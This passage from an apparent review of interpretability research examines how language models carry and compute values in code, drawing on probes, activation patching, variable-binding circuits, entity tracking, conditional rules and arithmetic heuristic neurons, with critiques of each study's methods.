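A successful probe shows that the state contains enough information to predict something, but not where that information comes from. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) tested whether a probe on the last state of the prompt could predict if the program Qwen3-4B was about to write would be correct. Prompt length alone gave a score (AUC) of 0.657, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the linear effect of length removed, the probe still scored 0.842. This rules out length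 as the main explanation, but the probe could still be detecting some other sign of an easy problem.

The earlier warning about copied inputs applies to sums as well as to parity. If a state contains copies of two numbers, a and b, but not their sum, a linear probe can give each candidate digit k the score

score(k) = k(a + b) − k²/2

For each k, this score is a linear function of a and b, and it is always highest at k = a + b. When a = 3 and b = 2, the candidates 4, 5 and 6 score 12, 12.5 and 12, so the probe outputs 5 even though the model has not added the two numbers. The probe could output 5 for `add_two(3)` as soon as both numbers had reached the final position.

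### Letting the model's own layers finish

Context-stripped decoding replaces the outside classifier with the rest of the model. Chen and colleagues adapted it from an earlier method called Patchscopes.

1. Run the model on the full prompt and store the hidden state at the final position after every layer.
2. Run the model again on the last line alone: `# The value of result is "`.
3. In this second run, replace the final-position state after layer ℓ with the stored state from the same layer.
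4. Let the remaining layers finish, then repeat with a fresh run for the next layer.

This is activation patching into a run whose prompt never contained the program. The remaining layers can attend to the few tokens of the last line but not to the code. If they still produce `5`, the single pasted vector contained all the information from the code needed to produce it.

The stripped prompt has its own preferences, however. Even without a pasted state, it strongly favours `1`, and the most likely digit is typically about fifteen times as probable as the least likely one. Chen and colleagues therefore run the stripped prompt unaltered and subtract its logits:

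corrected logits = patched logits − baseline logits

In an invented example, the unaltered prompt gives `1` a logit of 6.0 and `5` a logit of 3.3. After the patch, the logits are 6.2 and 5.8. The raw logit for `1` is still higher, but the patch has raised it by only 0.2 and the logit for `5` by 2.5, so the corrected reading is `5`.

The probe measures availability, which is whether an outside classifier can read the correct answer from the state. Context-stripped decoding tests whether the model's remaining layers can produce the answer from that state without the code, and so measures readiness.

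### Two landmarks in one run

Chen and colleagues summarise each run by two layers. One is the first layer at which the probe is correct. The other is the first layer at which the probe and context-stripped decoding are both correct. They call the interval between them "brewing". An invented run of `add_two(3)` through a 28-layer model, with layers numbered from 0 to 27, might look like this:

| Layers | Linear probe | Context-stripped decoding |
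|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | no single digit | 1 |
| 4–9 | 5 | 3 |
| 10–14 | 5 | 2 |
| 15–27 | 5 | 5 |

The probe is first correct at layer 4, and both readouts are first correct at layer 15. Brewing lasts 11 layers, or 39% of the model's depth.

The researchers generated 24,300 short Python programs and ran each one to check its single-digit answer. The programs fall into six families of 4,050 each: passing a value along unchanged, arithmetic, conditionals, function calls, loops, and the same loops written out as separate statements. The researchers tested sixteen models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The 10.7 layers mentioned earlier for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B are the average gap between these two landmarks. Across models, the gap ranged from 24% to 42% of the model's depth.

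Both landmarks record a first success, which may not last, so Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis counting a success only if it held for two or three layers in a row. The average gap stayed at around ten layers. But under the three-layer rule, only 74.6% of the runs that had reached joint correctness still did so. In the remaining quarter or so, the two readouts never agreed on the right answer for three consecutive layers. A small pilot on 200 programs with two-digit answers also found that the tens digit was available before it was ready.

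### Four outcomes

The landmarks and the model's final answer together give four outcomes. The shares below are for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, averaged over the six families. They leave out programs for which the probe was never correct, which make up 0.1% to 5.9% of each family.

| Outcome | Were both readouts ever correct at the same layer? | What else defines it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | Yes | The model writes the correct digit | 41.2% |
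| Overprocessed | Yes | The model writes something else | 26.5% |
| Misresolved | No | Context-stripped decoding settles on one digit in the late layers | 8.5% |
| Unresolved | No | No digit stands out in the late layers | 23.8% |

In the example, the two readouts agree on `5` at layer 15, so the run is resolved if the model writes `5` and overprocessed if it writes `6`. If they had never agreed on `5`, the outcome would depend on context-stripped decoding over the last quarter of the layers, here 21 to 27. The run would be misresolved if one digit had an average probability of at least 0.5 over those layers, and unresolved otherwise. The 0.5 threshold is a convention, but moving it between 0.4 and 0.6 changed the split between these two labels by at most 6.9 percentage points.

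The outcomes distinguish failures that look the same in a test score. For instance, more arithmetic steps mostly produced more overprocessed runs, while deeper function calls produced more unresolved ones. Larger Qwen2.5-Coder models generally had more resolved and fewer unresolved runs, but the overprocessed share stayed substantial.

The late layers also show signs of success that can be measured without knowing the right answer. Chen and colleagues combined three of them over the last quarter of the layers: how strongly context-stripped decoding concentrates on one candidate, how similar its probabilities are to the probe's, and how often the two readouts choose the same candidate. The combined score separated resolved runs from the rest with an AUC of 0.850.

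The model can still answer correctly in runs labeled "misresolved" or "unresolved." The two readouts were never correct together in 8,255 runs, including those where the probe always failed. The model wrote the right digit in 17.7% of these runs, compared with 10% for random guessing. Some of the programs were easy or contained the answer as a literal, but that does not explain all the correct answers.

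### Three interventions

If the labels describe real differences inside the model, altering runs with different labels should have different effects. Chen and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

The researchers began with the layer of first joint correctness. They took hidden states from layers before, at and after it and pasted them into the prompt `# The value of x is "`. This time the model could choose any token in its vocabulary, and the researchers subtracted no baseline. With states from two to eight layers earlier than the layer of first joint correctness, the model gave the correct answer in 3% to 18% of cases, depending on the family and the distance. With states from the layer itself, it did so in 20% to 44% of cases, an average rise of 21.2 percentage points.

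Something therefore changes around that layer. But the test is not fully independent, because the new prompt differs from the one that defined the landmark mainly in the variable's name. In every model family, more than half of the states counted as ready also failed to produce the answer when the model could choose from its full vocabulary, without a correction for the prompt's bias toward particular answers.

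For overprocessed runs, the researchers asked whether an earlier state could undo the error. They blended the state from the landmark into a later layer of the same run:

new state = 0.7 × later state + 0.3 × landmark state

Two layers after the landmark, this blend restored the correct answer in 47.8% of cases on average. The figure fell to about 35% at four layers and 26% at six. Replacing the later state outright restored only 10.4%, presumably because the layers that follow are suited to states from their own depth. As a control, the researchers applied the same blend to resolved runs. Depending on the family, 60% to 96% of those answers stayed correct, so the blend also damaged some runs that had been going well.

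Unresolved runs have no such point, so the researchers took the state from the first layer where the probe was correct and blended it into the state four layers before the end. This recovered the right answer in 22% to 38% of cases, while 84% to 100% of the resolved controls stayed correct. Replacing each wrong digit with a different one at random would give the right answer about 11% of the time.

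### What the partial rescues leave unexplained

About half of the overprocessed runs and most of the unresolved ones stayed wrong. An unresolved run may require further computation that a late copy of an early state cannot provide. If so, "available but never ready" may be a poor description of some of these runs, because the model never finished computing the answer.

The successful rescues also have more than one possible explanation. The blend adds information from the earlier state and shrinks the later state to 70% of its size. If that later state favoured a wrong digit, shrinking it would give later layers more influence over the result, and some answers might recover for this reason alone. The resolved controls measure how much damage the blend does, but they cannot separate the two effects. Blending in a state from an unrelated program would be a better test, because it would shrink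 the later state by the same amount without adding the right answer.

Chen and colleagues conclude that several late layers, rather than a single one, contribute to the wrong answer in overprocessed runs. They applied the logit lens to 84 of these runs that ended in a wrong digit. In 82, they could identify the layer from which the wrong digit stayed ahead of the right one, and in 65 it was one of the last six layers. Removing the part of that layer's attention output that favoured the wrong digit restored 13.4% of the answers. Doing the same to the MLP output restored 15.9%, and removing a random direction restored none.

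### How far the landmarks depend on the readout

The size of the gap depends partly on how Chen and colleagues define it. Joint correctness requires the probe to be correct, so it cannot come before the probe's first success. If context-stripped decoding first succeeds at layer 8 and the probe at layer 12, and both are correct at layer 12, the gap counts as zero rather than minus four. The probe was correct no later than context-stripped decoding in 74.2% of the samples, so the expected order is common but far from universal. The average gap does not reveal the exceptions because no gap can be negative.

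Dating availability from the first correct layer also makes it look early. Across models and families, the probes' average accuracy over the first 15% of layers (about four layers in a 28-layer model) ranged from 20% to 72%. Four independent readings with a 20% chance each would include at least one correct answer 59% of the time. Neighbouring layers give similar readings, so the true figure is lower, but a lucky success in an early layer can still be counted as the first correct layer. The average first success came at 10% to 19% of the model's depth, or around layers 3 to 5 of 28. Kudo and colleagues used a stricter standard, 90% accuracy over an entire held-out test set of arithmetic expressions.

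The gap between the probes' accuracy and the model's is another reason to doubt that the model has worked out the answer by the time the probe finds it. On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the best probes were right for 72% to 96% of the programs, depending on the program family. Counts reported by Chen and colleagues imply that the model itself wrote the correct digit for only about 46% of all programs. The model may often have the answer but fail to use it, which is how the researchers interpret the gap. Alternatively, the probe may finish part of the calculation itself, as in the addition example. Brewing would then include the time the model needs to compute the value, as well as any time it needs to make a finished value usable. Programs with branches are harder to solve with a linear formula, so this second explanation probably does not cover every case.

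Context-stripped decoding has the opposite bias and can make readiness look late. Deleting the program also deletes everything the model has stored at the program's tokens. For example, in a normal run, the final position could still collect an intermediate value from the token `result` at layer 18. The stripped run has lost that value, so the readout fails at layer 15 even if the model would answer correctly in the normal run. A late landmark may therefore mean that information had not yet reached the final position, rather than that it was there in an unusable form.

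Chen and colleagues checked the method by keeping the full prompt but blocking attention from the question to the code after a chosen layer, and by trying three other stripped prompts. In both checks, accuracy rose and fell across the layers much as before, with average correlations of 0.978 and 0.971. This is good evidence that the overall pattern does not depend on one prompt. But the correlations compare average accuracy at each layer, so they do not show that an individual program's landmark stays at the same layer. Blocking attention to the code also cuts off any information still held there, just as deleting the code does.

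The baseline subtraction can affect the labels directly. When the model answered correctly without any joint landmark, context-stripped decoding at the last layer agreed with the answer in only 28.4% of cases. Chen and colleagues suggest that the other answers depended on the code, or on some route that the stripped run does not reproduce. But after the last layer, the pasted state alone fixes the logits, so without the subtraction the method as described would return the model's own output. The disagreement must therefore come from the subtraction or from the method's grouping of all non-digit tokens into one option.

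The same effect could cause runs to be labeled overprocessed. If the patched logits in the earlier example, 6.2 for `1` and 5.8 for `5`, came from the last layer, the model would write `1` while the corrected reading was `5`. If the probe also read `5`, the run would count as overprocessed even though no later layer had overwritten anything. When Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis without the subtraction, availability still came before readiness in all sixteen models, but the joint landmarks and the shares of the four outcomes shifted. The evidence is therefore stronger for the order of availability and readiness than for the exact layer or the label assigned to any one program.

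## How a value is carried through assignments, state changes and conditions

In some programs the answer already stands in the text, and the model only has to find it.

```python
a = 7
d = 2
b = a
c = b
assert c ==
```

The answer is `7`, but no line contains both `c` and `7`. Copying the nearest digit would give `2`. To answer correctly, the model has to connect `c` to `b`, `b` to `a`, and `a` to `7`.

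Such programs suit activation patching because changing the `7` to a `3` keeps the program valid and the same length. They also contain no arithmetic, so the experiment can examine how the model retrieves a value separately from how it calculates one.

### Looking up one variable

Even in a single assignment such as `a = 7`, the vector at `a` cannot contain the `7`, because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The model must instead copy the name forward to the position of the `7`.

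*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes how a model determines whether the Python variable `current` started as `set()` or as an empty string. A head in layer 4 copies the name `current` to the token that holds the value. Later, a head in layer 6 matches the name against that copy and brings the information to the final token. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports the same two steps in a small transformer that looks up variables before adding them. One head labels each constant with its variable's name, and a head in the next layer finds the constant by that label.

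A chain of assignments needs several such lookups, each of which depends on the one before.

### Following a chain of assignments

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer from scratch only on chains of variable assignments. The model has 37.8 million parameters and 12 layers with 8 attention heads each. Each program has 16 assignments and a query such as `#z:`. Each assignment gives a single-letter variable either a digit or the value of another variable, and the model must write the queried variable's digit.

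One to four assignments, or "hops", link the queried variable to its digit. The other lines form distractor chains, some of which branch off the correct one. The researchers made long distractor chains common because models in early trials could do well just by picking the value at the end of the longest chain. After training on 450,000 programs, the model got more than 99.9% of unseen programs right. A second model, trained without 10% of the variable and digit combinations, did about as well, so memorised pairs do not explain the result.

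To trace the value, Wu and colleagues changed the digit at the root of the queried chain and patched activations from the changed program's run into the original program's run. A patch succeeded if the new digit became the model's top choice. The chain occupies different lines in different programs, so they selected patching sites by role: the token to the right of each `=` in the chain, the queried variable, and the final colon, which is the readout position.

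One of their examples contains this chain, here without its distractor lines:

```
b = 8
q = b
z = q
#z:
```

Suppose the changed version starts with `b = 3`. At first, only a patch at the `8` can turn the answer into 3. The information then moves along the chain as follows, where "head 6.5" means head 5 in layer 6.

| Movement | From | To | Main heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop | `8` in `b = 8` | `b` in `q = b` | 6.5 and, less strongly, 7.7 |
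| Second hop | `b` in `q = b` | `q` in `z = q` | 7.2, 8.3, 9.4 |
| Third hop | `q` in `z = q` | `z` in `#z:` | 7.2, 8.3, 9.4 |
| Output | `z` in `#z:` | the final colon | 11.2, 11.3, 11.7 |

Head 8.3 contributes to both the second and the third hop. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that the value has a similar form at each token, so the same head can move it from different places. Because head 8.3 works on all positions at once, it can move a value only one hop further in a single run, and the next hop requires another head.

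The lookups appear to use labels, as in the single-variable case. At the tokens to the right of `=`, Wu and colleagues found 10 directions that encode the digit and 26 that encode the name of the variable on the left. Swapping only the digit directions between two programs had the expected effect on the answer in 92.17% of cases, and swapping only the name directions did so in 87.08%.

### What the model works out before the query

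Wu and colleagues also trained linear probes at the end of each line to read out the value of every variable. At the best layer, the probes got 30.87% of the assigned variables right and recovered the complete table of values only 8.90% of the time. The researchers conclude that the model tracks only the bindings it needs.

The query comes last, so the model computes the vector at `b` in `q = b` before the input shows which bindings are needed. That vector is the same whether the program then queries `z` or an unrelated variable, so if it contains the 8 when the answer depends on that value, it also contains the 8 when the answer doesn't. A better reading of the probe result is that the values are spread over the lines, each near the variable it belongs to, and no single vector contains the whole table.

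This account does not fully explain long chains. In four-hop programs, the patching effect disappears after the second assignment, although the model answers these programs almost perfectly. The model also stays accurate on chains of up to 13 hops, as long as the digit is not on the first two lines. If each hop takes one layer and the first happens in layer 6, a 12-layer model could complete only about six hops.

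The 13-hop programs may be easier than they look, which could partly explain the result. If they also have 16 assignments, only three lines fall outside the chain, so there are few other digits that could be confused with the correct one. The value may also reach the end by a route that changing the root digit cannot reveal.

### The first-line shortcut

The model learned to follow chains only in the last of three phases. For the first 800 training steps, it learned only that the answer is a digit, and its accuracy was about 12%. Between steps 1,200 and 14,000, accuracy rose to 56% because the model learned to give the digit on the first line or, in some cases, the second. This answer is often right because the researchers' method of generating programs tends to put the roots of long chains near the top, and the first line must contain a digit, as no variable exists yet. The general mechanism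 for following chains emerged between steps 34,000 and 105,400 and raised accuracy to over 99%. Training runs from six random starting points all went through these phases.

The shortcut for line 1 remained in the finished model, but the one for line 2 disappeared. When the answer is on line 1 and the chain has two or more hops, the digit goes to the final colon at layer 1 without passing through the chain. From early in training to the end, patching the colon at layer 2 changed the answer in more than 80% of programs whose answer is on line 1.

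Wu and colleagues describe the general mechanism as built on top of the shortcut, overriding it when the shortcut would give the wrong answer. A test with other program lengths supports this. Accuracy stayed high for programs of 2 to 25 lines when the answer was on line 2 or later, but when the answer was on line 1, accuracy fell sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. The shortcut depends on the program length the model was trained on, and the general mechanism evidently does not take over when the shortcut fails.

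A model can reach the correct answer by different routes in two programs with equally long chains, depending only on where the digit appears. Averaging patching results over both kinds of program would suggest a mixed mechanism that may not occur in any single run. For this reason, Wu and colleagues looked for attention heads using only programs with the answer after line 2.

Whether a model moves beyond a shortcut also depends on its training data. *Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026) uses statements that repeat a name's old value several times before giving it a new one. A model can answer with a shortcut, suppressing repeated values, or with the more general method of retrieving the latest value. Including only two copies of the old value weakens the evidence for the shortcut, but this did not reliably lead models to learn the general method. In four of five settings, the retrieval circuit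 failed to form within the training budget.

### When a variable gets a new value

Reassignment adds a difficulty that chains do not have. After `x = 3` and `x = 5`, matching the name `x` finds two candidate values, and the model also has to select the later one.

Models can confuse a variable's current value with an earlier one. In *When Context Changes* (2026), which tests variables with repeated reassignments, 331 of 333 wrong answers were old values of the right variable. The most recent old value came up more often than expected by chance.

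A model could handle state changes by updating a record of the current state as it processes the text, or by working out the current value only when the question comes. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, tested these possibilities in pretrained models, mainly CodeLlama-13B. Their prompts, written in English rather than code, describe seven boxes and their contents, list changes such as "Put the watch into Box 1", and end with "Box 1 contains the". The changes can put an object into a box, remove one, or move one between boxes.

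Tang and colleagues first trained probes on the last token of the prompt. Probes that predicted the location of every object were less than 30% accurate on objects mentioned in the text, compared with about 12% for guessing. Probes that predicted whether an object was in the queried box were nearly 90% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. The second result overstates how well the probes worked, because most objects are not in the queried box. For objects that were in it, the probes had 63% recall and only 57% precision.

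The probes did much worse at the box numbers within the individual changes, where they found 29% of the objects with a precision of 13%. If the model applied the changes one after another across its layers, the earlier contents of the queried box should have been readable in earlier layers than the final contents, but they weren't. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant objects in parallel once it reaches the question.

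The evidence favours gathering, with two reservations. First, a linear probe on one token can miss a record that the model spreads over many tokens, as Wu and colleagues' model does. Second, CodeLlama-13B is poor at the task, and a model that tracked the boxes reliably might work differently. With the bare prompt used for these experiments, CodeLlama-13B listed the exact contents of a non-empty box in 12.6% of cases after one change to that box and 2.4% after seven. Llama-3.1-70B gave similar probing results. With two worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy was 91.3% and 57.3%, but the probing experiments used no examples, and without them its accuracy was below 30% in both cases.

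### The heads that retrieve an object

Tang and colleagues used path patching to find out how CodeLlama-13B retrieves an object, working backwards from the answer. They wrote a second version of each prompt with different objects throughout, and replaced one attention head's output at a time with its output from that version. They labelled the heads with the largest direct effect on the correct object's probability group A. They then found the heads that affected the answer through group A, labelled these group B, and repeated the step to find groups C and D. They did this separately for objects in the opening description and for objects that a later sentence puts into a box.

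In the order in which information flows, the groups are:

| Group | Where it acts | What it does | Heads (description / put) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | The box number in the earlier sentence, early layers | Collects the object's position in the sequence | 10 / 21 |
| C | The box number in the question, middle layers | Fetches that position from the earlier mention of the box | 25 / 40 |
| B | The last token, middle layers | Fetches the position from the box number in the question | 26 / 20 |
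| A | The last token, late layers | Attends to the object and raises its logit | 45 / 37 |

The two circuits share a fair number of heads in groups A and B but few in C and D. Even so, the group D heads from one circuit could largely replace those of the other. Different heads can therefore perform the same function for a description and for a later change, and a list of heads found using one kind of sentence may be incomplete for another.

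Group B passes group A the object's position, such as "the second one mentioned", rather than the object itself. The model retrieves the word only at the end.

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) calls this pattern a lookback. The model makes two copies of a piece of reference information. One stays next to the content it refers to and serves as an address, while the other goes to a later token and serves as a pointer. When the model needs the content, attention matches the pointer to the address and brings the content forward.

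Their clearest evidence comes from Llama-3-70B and short stories in which two characters fill containers with drinks. One story mentions "beer" first and "coffee" second, and the correct answer is "coffee". In the other, the correct answer is "tea", the first drink mentioned. Copying the last token's state from the "tea" story into the "coffee" story after layer 56 made the model answer "tea". Copying it between layers 34 and 52 made the model answer "beer", which is the first drink in the "coffee" story but the correct answer to neither. At those layers, the state must have encoded which drink to fetch but not yet the drink itself.

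In the assignment-chain experiments, Wu and colleagues' two programs differ only in the root digit, so a pointer meaning "the answer is on line 5" would be identical in both runs and patching could not detect it. The missing signal in the four-hop programs could be such a pointer, though they did not test for one. Detecting one would require two programs with the same digits arranged differently.

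### Removing a value

After "Remove the jar from Box 2", CodeLlama-13B marks the jar as removed everywhere instead of cutting only the link between the jar and Box 2.

Probes could detect the mark at both the object and the box number in the removal sentence, and were more accurate at the box number. Tang and colleagues then erased the mark at each place separately. When they erased it at the object, in early layers, the model named the removed object again. Erasing it at the box number did not have this effect.

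The shortcut causes no errors in the original test because every object exists only once. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote three kinds of prompt in which the shortcut should fail, with 300 examples of each. The table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from a box that has none, then asks about the box with the hat | 84% | 49% |
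| Two boxes contain a pill, the text removes one, then asks about the other box | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach, puts it in another box, then asks about that box | 62% | 1% |

In the first two situations, erasing the mark at the best layer brought the object back in 59% to 74% of the failures. For the peach, it did so in only 24% of CodeLlama-13B's failures, probably because the model also has to get the order of the two changes right.

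Programs often create the second situation. If lists `a` and `b` both contain 3, then `a.remove(3)` should leave `b` unchanged. A code model with the same shortcut would tend to remove 3 from `b` as well, but Tang and colleagues did not test this.

### Evaluating a condition, then selecting an answer

A condition requires the model to decide which of two values applies before it retrieves one. *Test, then Route* (Thavarasa and Sukumar, 2026) studied this with rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". The rules are again in natural language. Each prompt gives a rule, eight worked examples, and then a number for the model to apply the rule to.

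For the number 7, the condition is true and the answer is "dog". Changing the 7 to a 3 changes both the condition's truth value and the answer, so it cannot show which of the two a site contains. To separate the two, Thavarasa and Sukumar also swapped the words in the rule, so that numbers above 5 give "cat". They copied the readout position's state from three other prompts into the run on the original prompt. The two right-hand columns show the expected answer in each case.

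| Source prompt | Condition | Its own answer | If the state contains the condition | If the state contains the answer word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule, number 3 | false | cat | cat | cat |
| Swapped rule, number 7 | true | cat | dog | cat |
| Swapped rule, number 3 | false | dog | cat | dog |

In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, the results followed the condition column from layer 20 to layer 22, then switched almost completely to the answer word at layer 23. For example, patches from the swapped rule with the number 7 never changed the answer up to layer 22, but changed it in 99% of cases at layer 23.

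The order was the same in the larger models, but the change was more gradual. In Gemma-3-12B, the condition was clearest at layer 27 and the answer word became dominant at layer 32 for English prompts. In Qwen3-8B, the corresponding layers were 23 and 30. Across three models and six languages, 17 of 18 combinations met the criteria the researchers had set in advance for a separate condition stage.

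The experiment does not quite prove that the state in this stage contains "true" or "false", because it might contain the number instead. If a patch delivered a 3 and the later layers compared it with 5, the answers would still match the condition column in every row. A source prompt with the rule "greater than 7" and the number 6 would separate the two explanations. Its condition is false, so pasting "false" into the original run should give "cat", while pasting the number 6 should give "dog", because 6 is greater than 5. Thavarasa and Sukumar acknowledge that they did not run this test.

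They offer other evidence for a truth value. Patching along a single direction for true and false reproduced 67% of the effect, compared with 3% for a random direction. But a direction that separates large numbers from small ones could do the same. They also found that patching the position of the queried number changed the answer most often around layers 14 and 15 and had no effect by layer 20, and they infer that the model evaluates the condition there. However, the number is the only token that differs between the two prompts, so a patch at its position may supply another number, which makes the result better evidence of when the information leaves that position than of what happens to it there.

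Selecting the answer was less separable. In each model, the researchers trained a small set of directions that switched "dog" and "cat" in every held-out case. The same directions switched "fox" and "owl" in at most 1.3% of cases, so they do not control a general choice between the two branches of a rule. Testing only the original pair would have wrongly suggested that they did. In Gemma-3-4B, the directions also switched "dog" and "cat" when the rule was in Tamil or Chinese, which shows that they are tied to the two answer words and not to the language of the rule.

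### From toy programs to pretrained code models

In all three accounts, the answer reaches the readout position late. Before that, the model moves a digit in the assignment chains, an object's position in the box prompts, and apparently the result of a comparison in the conditional rules. These differences come partly from the experiments. Changing a root digit reveals where the digit goes, while rearranging objects or swapping the words of a rule can reveal pointers and conditions.

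The accounts also seem to differ on when a model determines the value. Wu and colleagues' model resolves much of a chain before the query, whereas CodeLlama-13B appears to gather the relevant information only when it reaches the question. But CodeLlama-13B's behaviour with boxes is weak evidence about how it would handle `c = b`, because the tasks differ. Each sentence about Box 1 names both the box and the object, so a model can find all the relevant sentences in parallel by matching the number. In the chain from `c` to `7`, the line with the 7 does not mention `c`, so the model can find it only through other lines. If it gathered the information at the end, it would need several lookups in successive layers.

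A model trained from scratch shows in detail one way an ordinary transformer can learn to follow assignments without a special memory component. It does not show that a pretrained model works the same way. The head numbers and layers apply only to the model trained from scratch. Its first-line shortcut comes from how the researchers generated programs, and a model trained on real code would have different shortcuts. Its training programs also had no meaningful names, comments or function calls, and its layers did not have to support thousands of other tasks.

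There is less direct evidence from pretrained models. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work that traced variable lookup in LLaMA-13B to nine attention heads and one MLP block at the final token, so a compact mechanism is at least plausible there. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) tracked Pythia-1.4B's attention patterns during training, using chains such as `a = 42; b = a;` and similar chains in English. Attention from a name to what it refers to developed later in code than in English and remained shallower, which the paper attributes partly to the small share of code in the training data. This evidence consists only of attention weights, without patching, so it shows where the model could draw information from but not whether its answer depended on that information.

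## Which components compute a value that the code does not state

In the assignment chains, the model only had to move a digit that was already in the program. For a call such as `add_two(3)`, it has to compute the answer, because `5` appears nowhere in the code. Attention heads can bring the 3 and the 2 to the readout position, but some component then has to turn them into a 5. For simple arithmetic, researchers have traced much of this computation to individual neurons in the MLP blocks of the middle and later layers.

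### Heuristic neurons

The output of an MLP block is a sum with one term for each neuron:

MLP output = Σ (activation of neuron n) × (output vector of neuron n)

A neuron's activation is a single number that depends on the prompt, while its output vector is the same for every prompt. If that vector points in a similar direction to the output matrix's rows for certain numbers, the neuron raises the logits of those numbers whenever it is active.

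In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined such neurons in four models, mainly Llama-3-8B, using prompts like `226 - 68 =`. One neuron in layer 24 is highly active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. Its output vector raises the logits of numbers in that range, including the correct answer, 158, but also 163 and 171. Other neurons respond to different patterns, such as an even first number or a result with a certain remainder. The researchers call them heuristic neurons because each one follows a rough rule that only narrows down the answer.

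Neurons that each follow a rough rule, or heuristic, can together pick out one number. Suppose one neuron raises the score of every number from 150 to 180, another does so for every number ending in 8, and a third for every number from 140 to 160. 158 is the only number whose score all three raise. Real heuristic neurons are less tidy, and those that respond to just one of the two input numbers often write information for later layers instead of promoting an answer.

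Nikankin and colleagues found these neurons by patching whole components first and then single neurons. About 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough to preserve most of the model's preference for the right answer. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the top neurons for each operation to at least one recognisable pattern. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation are not important for the other three.

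The researchers confirmed that these neurons matter by disabling them. When they disabled every neuron of one type, accuracy on the prompts that fit its pattern fell by an average of 29 points from 95%. Most answers were still correct, partly because other neurons supported them. Disabling neurons from all the types that applied to a given prompt reduced accuracy much more. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 of these neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, even in early versions of the model saved during training.

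In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the incorrect ones had more matching neurons on average, so the model's errors do not seem to come from too few rules applying. The incorrect answers had less total support for the right number, but the average difference was slight.

Kantamneni and Tegmark give a more unified account in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a generalised helix, a curve that advances while circling. They propose that the models add by combining positions on this curve, much as one can add hours by turning the hand of a clock. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a neuron that responds to remainders could be responding to a position on a circle. Nikankin and colleagues argue that such periodic features are only one part of the mechanism.

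A model can also use the same components to answer questions that don't look like arithmetic. According to Goodfire's *a geometric calculator*, Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. The model might likewise compute values in code using neurons that it uses for ordinary sums.

### The same sum in symbols, text and code

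*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* tests this in the base models Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B. Each problem appears as a symbolic expression, a word problem and Python code. The answer is always a whole number from 0 to 999, which these models write as one token.

For each format and operation, the researchers collected 200 problems that the model solved. They used half to find the important neurons and half for testing. They used attribution patching to pick 2,000 candidate neurons per layer at the last prompt token, then narrowed these to 200 with exact patching. In Llama-3-8B, they searched from layer 16 onwards. A linear probe on that model first passed 50% accuracy at layer 19 in all three formats, so the answer becomes readable at about the same depth in each.

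The researchers then kept only the neurons on all three lists. The proportion of neurons shared between formats was highest when the lists held the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and it fell as the lists grew. The most important neurons therefore tend to be shared, while less important ones tend to be specific to one format.

Two interventions tested whether the shared neurons compute the result. The first replaced the activations of all other late MLP neurons with averages. Keeping about 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer was enough to come close to the full model's score on addition and subtraction, while scores on multiplication and division rose more gradually as more neurons were kept. The second replaced only the shared neurons, and the score dropped quickly. Keeping random sets of the same size gave much lower scores, and replacing them lowered the score only slightly.

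A model can score high on this measure and still write the wrong number, because the researchers, like Nikankin and colleagues, divide the correct answer's logit by the highest logit. If the correct answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong number has 20, the score is 0.95. The researchers also left attention and all the earlier layers intact, so the shared neurons are sufficient only as a replacement for the late MLP blocks.

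In a third test, the researchers took problems that the model solved in one format but failed in another, copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one, and counted how many answers this corrected. The last column of the table gives the results for Llama-3-8B when the successful run used code and the failed run used symbolic arithmetic. The middle columns show how often a shared neuron received exactly the same pattern labels in all three formats.

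| Operation | Shared neurons | Same labels in all formats | Expected by chance | Failures corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 784 | 53.9% | 5.2% | over 97% |
| Subtraction | 803 | 23.5% | 0.9% | over 97% |
| Multiplication | 733 | 20.1% | 2.4% | 80–85% |
| Division | 768 | 24.8% | 2.1% | varied with the number of neurons |

Copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost nothing. For division, recovery declined as the researchers copied more neurons, perhaps because the larger sets included some that behave differently in code.

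The labels agree far more often than chance, but the paper's claim that shared neurons "implement the same heuristics" is too strong given an average exact match of 30.6%. A neuron can have several labels, and partial agreement is much more common than an exact match. Across the three formats, the label sets overlap by 0.64 on average, where 1 means identical sets.

The paper also concludes that a model fails in one format because the shared neurons are in the wrong state, not because it uses different neurons. The transfer results support this only in part. Since a neuron's output vector never changes, copying in activations from a successful run pushes the failed run towards the same number. This could repair the answer even if the error happened much earlier, such as when the two numbers never properly reached the last token. A stricter control would transfer activations from equally important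 neurons that are specific to the successful format.

The main experiments also transfer activations only into symbolic arithmetic, never into code. Code was the easiest format for multiplication. Llama-3-8B solved 96.9% of the problems in code, 75.4% in symbols and 65.3% in words, while Llama-3.2-1B solved 73.3%, 21.0% and 48.2%. The results therefore show that activations from a code run can repair a symbolic calculation, but not how to repair a failed calculation in code.

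### How the numbers reach the last token

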